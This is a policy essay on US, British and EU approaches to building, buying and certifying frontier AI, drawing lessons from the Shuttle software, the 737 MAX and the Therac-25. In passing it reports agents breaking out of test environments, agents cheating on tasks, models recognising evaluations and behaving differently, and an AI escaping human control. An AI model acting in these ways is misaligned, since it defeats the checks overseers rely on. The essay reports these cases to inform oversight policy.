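The US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the government employs few of the people who work there. Universities, firms and non-profit groups operate 16 of the 17 under contract. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the laboratories' computers and data and train AI models for scientific research. The department signed agreements with two dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so this public programme relies on the firms that build the commercial models. Since 2024 the National Science Foundation has run a pilot that gives academics free computing time, much of which companies donate.

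Public institutions in Switzerland have built a language model called Apertus. Two federal technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025 and published how they had trained it. It is far weaker than the best commercial models, but outsiders can examine it in ways that the leading vendors do not allow.

The US government has lost some of the people who could judge the software it buys. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of fewer than 100 technologists it had set up in 2014. The team wrote software for other agencies and coached them on hiring and supervising contractors. That December the government's personnel office announced the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Large technology firms, some of which sell AI to the government, agreed to consider people who complete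 their terms for jobs.

Tech Force could bring in useful skills, but on a system as complex as the Shuttle's flight software, its members would leave just as they became useful. A technologist who hopes to work for a vendor next may also be reluctant to reject that vendor's product.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI has to agree with the seller on what the system may be used for. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives most of these dates, drawing on the appeals court's opinion:

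| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
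| August 27 | A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

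The two courts ruled on different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one risk designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

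The Washington court upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's worry that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

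The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In most of the earlier software cases, the customer asked too little of a lax supplier, but here the supplier was stricter than its customer. Anthropic restricted the use of its AI in autonomous weapons because, it said, AI was not yet reliable enough. That restriction resembles a manufacturer's operating limit, like the test limits that NASA let Boeing exceed on Starliner. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is a judgment about civil rights. A company may decline such work, but a government can reasonably reply that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do.

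The Pentagon also had good reason to worry about reliability, because a customer cannot easily tell what a vendor's model will refuse to do. But military testers could measure how often Claude refuses in realistic missions, if enough testers remain after Hegseth's 2025 cuts.

Unlike VA with its records system, the Pentagon had another supplier and could have just switched. By also punishing Anthropic, it gave other vendors a reason to keep quiet about what their products cannot safely do. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but the MAX and the Therac-25 both show how much harm a supplier's silence can do.

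### A state-led project

The best-known call for a government AI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

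The commission proposed contracting out the system's development rather than having civil servants build it. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes its call for multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies". This arrangement is closer to the F-35, with its delays and its dispute over data rights, than to NASA's Moon rocket.

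NASA's software for the Moon rocket gives more support to government-led work, although Kennedy Space Center's part of it was late. A rocket program can tolerate delay, but in a project meant to win a race, delay would mean defeat, and managers would have a strong reason to cut back on testing, as the Marine Corps did with the F-35's mission data.

Others want the state to own the firms outright. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the US government should seize AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He considers control of such a dangerous technology a matter of sovereignty, distrusts the companies' executives, and points out that the public cannot see what happens inside their laboratories. He would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

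Government ownership did not make the manufacturer of the Therac-25 more open. A government could use inspection powers to get access to AI laboratories without owning them. Seizing the laboratories might also drive away their staff, and the Shuttle's software depended on people with an average of 13 years' experience.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run AGI development but asks what would make such a project safer. She notes that experts dispute whether the Defense Production Act could support one without the approval of Congress or the courts. Her proposals include:

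- Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities.
- Urgent warnings would travel on a channel like the one US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
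- Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case, so that they stayed anonymous.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team would check the managers' work.

These would fix weaknesses seen in the software cases. VA's project office did not tell Congress about the harm its staff had reported, and the Pentagon's test office could not halt the F-35, whereas the proposed board could stop a training run. The board would still depend on a government that wanted the project to succeed, and a president can remove watchdogs, as Trump did when he fired inspectors general in 2025.

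### One project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines three possible effects of Western governments merging all AGI development into one project.

A single Western AI project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. But regulation could also slow a race between firms, and competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and customers may prefer the safer product. China might respond to a merger of Western projects by speeding up its own work.

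A merged project would offer thieves fewer targets and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than several small projects.

Building the most capable AI in a single project would concentrate power. No rival could expose the project's wrongdoing, and it would work more closely with the president and have less reason to share its best systems than competing firms would. A government could require the project to license its models to competing companies, but it could later drop that rule, whereas a firm with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

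Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure. It asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power".

Having several projects provides a backup when one system fails to do its job, as when NASA could bring Starliner's astronauts home on Crew Dragon, but it does not help when a failure in any one project could hurt everyone. Suppose that four firms each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. A single project would then be safer unless its own risk rose above 7.8 percent, perhaps because it had no competitors to examine its work. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the disagreement is about them.

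The 737 MAX is a reason to doubt that customers will reward safety. Airlines bought the aircraft without knowing how its software worked, and competition for sales pushed Boeing towards avoiding extra pilot training. Forethought itself says that competition improves safety only to the extent that customers care about safety and can tell which products are safer.

Having several AI firms does not prevent concentrated power either. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because each company head can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions.

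### Foreign rivals and international projects

A government project could also provoke a foreign rival. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data firm Scale AI, make this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the work, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking such dominance. They think a Manhattan Project for AI would be too large to hide and would invite such attacks.

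This argument counts more against racing than against government ownership. China would have the same reason to worry if an American company were about to gain that advantage, especially one working closely with the Pentagon. An openly declared national programme might still look more threatening, because it would leave no doubt about what the advantage was for. The software cases don't help here, because no foreign government had reason to sabotage the Shuttle's flight software to preserve the balance of power.

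Another group would have countries develop such AI jointly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called in 2017 for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre that its mostly European member states fund and govern together. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), proposing that only one international body be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *An international project to develop AGI*, part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), weighs the arguments for and against such a project and includes a plain-English draft treaty, though its author does not plan to continue the work.

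An international project would ease the fear that one country will dominate, but CERN is an awkward model for it. CERN's founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas a project meant to contain dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret. The project would also have several governments as customers, and testing software across the three Artemis programmes was difficult even within a single agency, NASA.

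### Firms under public supervision

The Trump administration has chosen to leave development to the firms. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei spoke in favour of cooperation at the White House that day, four days after losing to the Pentagon in court.

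On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he had just ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". It will coordinate the government's work on AI and try to keep the United States in the lead, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Its four leaders are the heads of national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump did not say what powers the force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and nothing in the announcement suggests that it will build AI itself.

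The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, also runs the office behind the Tech Force, so the group could hire technical staff quickly. The group's mandate is less encouraging because the same people must both promote American leadership in AI and protect the public from AI.

Hart and colleagues' theory gives no clear answer about private development of high-stakes AI, because innovation is valuable there but cutting costs can do a lot of harm. The theory also assumes that the customer cares about the harm, whereas a company that buys an AI model has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from someone else's misuse of it. A regulator would have to look after those strangers' interests.

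Anthropic is promoting a bill to set federal AI rules. According to Ackerman, the draft would let regulators block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permitting any smaller harm. That reading is unfair if ordinary liability law still applies below those limits. But the limits are high enough that such a rule would not have covered the Therac-25, which injured or killed six people.

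### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Engineers wrote the Shuttle's software to match written requirements, and IBM's verifiers could check the code against them line by line. Developers train an AI model on huge amounts of data, and its abilities emerge without anyone having written them down. Nobody can read its billions of parameters the way the verifiers read code. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise even the developers. This makes Hart and colleagues' problem of incomplete contracts worse for AI, because a buyer cannot specify in advance behaviour that the seller cannot predict.

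The Shuttle's software could not hurt anyone until it controlled a vehicle. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that an AI model could cause a catastrophe while its developer is still training it or using it only internally, for instance if thieves stole it or it escaped human control. An inspection just before release, when the FAA and NASA make their main decisions, could come too late.

AI companies also sell the same model to millions of customers. NASA could delay a Shuttle flight because it was the only user, but if the Pentagon refuses a model, the company can keep selling it to everyone else. Protecting the public therefore requires a law, because a contract can protect the government only as a customer. Wide use helps developers find common faults quickly, much as flying cargo before astronauts did for SpaceX. It is less useful for finding rare faults. The Patriot's clock error, for example,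 appeared only when soldiers used the system in a way its designers had not expected.

Because the government did not commission these models, it did not gain the knowledge or legal rights that a customer normally gains. Private investors paid for most of the leading AI, so the government cannot claim the broad rights it usually has over software it funded. A government that took over an AI company would start out in VA's position with Oracle, depending on a product its own staff did not build and do not fully understand.

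Some of the software lessons still apply. The programs that control what a model can access and when it must stop are ordinary code that engineers can specify, read and test. The Shuttle team's habit of searching for the causes of every fault, and for related faults, also transfers. The Swiss team behind Apertus has shown that public institutions can train a model, although a modest one. A government that does so gains staff who know from experience how training goes wrong, and it would need such people to direct a national project or to negotiate with or regulate a vendor.

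## Who should certify high-stakes AI

In the United States, Britain and the European Union, no public body has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, whereas the FAA has to approve an airliner. Developers decide when to release a model, and some let governments or private testers try it first. China comes closer to an approval system, because companies there must register public chatbots with the internet regulator after a security assessment that concentrates on banned content.

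### How developers judge their own models

Several leading developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and describe the protections the company will add if a model crosses it. The company's own staff test each new model and decide which thresholds it has reached.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

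Anthropic set the threshold, chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, much as Boeing proposed the hazard class for MCAS. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But each company writes its own framework, and the law does not require outside checks of the test results. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the weaknesses of this law and of New York's similar RAISE Act. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs a non-profit that promotes AI audits, wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of individual models.

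### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which is not a regulator. Developers give it access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements, but it cannot block a release. It can test models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission, as it did with models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek in 2025.

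President Trump created a second route in June 2026 with an executive order on AI models that are unusually good at hacking. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Security agencies build classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
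3. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA director both helps set the standard and judges whether models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards first. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would examine, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

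The White House settled the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official would not immediately say what the tests measured or who would see the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but the public cannot tell what passing means if the criteria are secret.

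Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a directorate of a government department. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

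The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on November 30 that independent experts should be able to check developers, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", and presented this as a principle for international talks. On December 6 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a domestic law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that regulating alone could restrict Britain's access to technology developed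 abroad. The risk is real, since a developer could choose not to offer its model in Britain. But under the present arrangement, a foreign government's request was enough to interrupt Britain's testing.

### Private testers

Outside companies with no official role also test AI. In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes figures on how often AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them. Customers can use such figures to compare products, which airlines could not do with MCAS.

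The tracker does not certify anything. A low cheating rate is weak evidence about other dangers, such as help with weapons. The firm also does testing for AI developers, including Anthropic.

Developers may also control what a tester publishes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) does not give Anthropic's reasons. A company may have good security reasons for redactions, but readers cannot check them unless a third party sees the full text.

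### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as Claude, differently from "high-risk" systems built for particular uses. Developers of general-purpose models do not need a certificate. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

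The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out its right to demand access, including to source code, and to appoint independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can use this right when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission's scientific advisers raise an alert about a serious risk. These powers are much stronger than the British institute's. But Stan reported in July that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

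High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Some need a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. European Commission's *Article 43* and its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give these rules and dates:

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
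|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

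The EU postponed these rules by a year or more in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the uses that providers now assess themselves, but it must consider whether enough qualified bodies exist.

Two of the rules resemble those that Boeing used for the 737 MAX:

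- If a provider has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without certification until it significantly changes the design.
- An AI component counts as performing a safety function only if the provider intends it to. The law also covers components whose failure would endanger people, so a provider cannot escape simply by describing its product differently, but regulators will have to check such descriptions.

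### Self-certification

Under self-certification, the developer tests its own system, declares that it meets the rules and keeps the evidence in case a regulator asks for it. The developer pays for the work and is liable for any harm. Self-certification is fast and relies on the people who know the model best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, wrote in a technical report that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes.

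That is true, but internal checks cannot replace outside ones either, as AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 showed.

Making a company pay for the harm it causes encourages careful testing, as defenders of self-certification can argue, but only for harm the company can afford. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what preventing the disaster would be worth. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers would cover.

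### Licensed private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors, given secure access to confidential information, verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

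The audits would also cover information security, safety decisions, and AI that a company uses only internally. Internal use matters because AI agents have already broken out of developers' test environments.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have the state license private verification organisations. An early draft also gave developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

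Auditors have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this incentive in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less.

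A government could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning their auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can audit an AI developer, and those firms may hope to sell other services to the same developers.

Courts can also hold auditors liable. The notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021, after years of conflicting rulings, a French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it may also lead them to certify only narrow claims or refuse the riskiest clients.

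### Government testing

A public agency could test each powerful model itself and refuse permission to release it. Taxpayers could pay for this, or developers could through fees, as drug companies do at the FDA. The developer would remain liable for harm, but victims would find it hard to sue the agency. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that victims of two aircraft fires could not sue the FAA over how it had certified the aircraft.

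Agencies struggle to hire enough experts and may take too long to review systems. Britain's institute has recruited strong technical staff at below private-sector salaries, so the hiring problem is at least partly solvable. Delay is harder to avoid, but a fixed review period, like the 30 days in the American order, would limit it.

Critics of government control worry more about political interference. A government that buys AI, promotes it and quarrels with its makers might approve or block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the uses of Claude shows why a developer might fear this. The usual protection is an agency with its own legal mandate, published criteria and decisions that companies can challenge in court. The criteria in the current American arrangement are not published.

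### Certification by company staff

A regulator could instead appoint employees of the AI company to make findings on its behalf, as the FAA does at Boeing. The company would pay their salaries and remain liable for its products. One advantage for AI is that insiders can watch a model throughout its training, before outside testers see it.

The 737 MAX showed how an employer can pressure employees who certify its products on the regulator's behalf. The pressure could be stronger at an AI company, where many employees own shares and might lose money by delaying a release. Delegation also requires a regulator that can supervise the delegates. The FAA had decades of experience and still fell short, and no AI regulator has comparable experience.

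Burnham's idea of embedded experts would avoid some of this if the experts worked for the government or an independent body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and limits how long each one stays to stop them from becoming too close to the operator.

For the most dangerous models, a combination of methods looks better than any single one. Developers would test first, auditors assigned by a regulator would check their work, and the regulator would repeat the most important tests and could stop a release. The Shuttle's software went through similar layers, and each layer found errors that the others had missed.

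### Applying the software cases

The MAX delegates needed protection from their employer, and company staff who certify AI would too. A regulator should approve their appointment and dismissal, keep their pay independent of release dates and let them report problems without telling their managers. Other employees also need protection, which the Commons committee found lacking in Britain.

A regulator must also be able to repeat tests. Suppose a developer submits 200 test results and ten are wrong. If the regulator reruns 20 chosen at random, it has about a 66 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten. If only one result is wrong, the chance is 10 percent, and that result could be the most important one. The regulator therefore needs to know enough to choose the tests that the safety case depends on. It also needs its own computers, because a developer could otherwise influence the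 test conditions.

Access rights should be in law, as Britain's 17 days without access show. But they do little good if nobody uses them, as NASA found when it failed to obtain Boeing's simulator data for Starliner. The EU could avoid this by evaluating some models every year, even if nobody has raised a concern, though the present law seems to call for a reason first.

Independent checks also need funding that is hard to cut. NASA's Shuttle managers wanted to end outside software checking in 1992 because the software had become so reliable, and the Pentagon halved its test office in 2025. A long period without an AI accident would also tempt officials to cut checks, even though the checks might be the reason for it. A levy on developers, set by law and paid directly to the testing body, would be harder to cut than a yearly budget.

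### No standard for a safe model

Certifiers need criteria to judge a system against. Aviation has numerical limits on how often a failure may happen and a standard for developing software, but no equivalent exists for powerful general-purpose AI models. The first gap the Commons committee listed was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

The science may not yet support such a standard. The AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in late November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

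Governments could start by specifying the work AI developers must do, as aviation does for software. They could require certain tests, an account of every serious incident and a search for related faults. These requirements would probably improve developers' habits, but following them would not show that a model was safe, just as following aviation's software standard did not show that Boeing's requirements for MCAS were safe.

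Tests cover only a small sample of what a model can do. If testers make 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, they can be 95 percent confident only that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar requests. At that rate, 1 million requests could still produce up to about 300 dangerous answers. Attackers would also search for unusual wordings that the testers had not tried.

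A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and examine a model's internal workings, but neither method is reliable enough to establish that the model will behave the same way in real use.

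Developers also keep changing their models, and changes to finished software often introduce faults. The EU requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system described in advance. For general-purpose models, a regulator would have to decide whether a certificate is still valid after the model gets extra training or a new tool that lets it send emails or run code.
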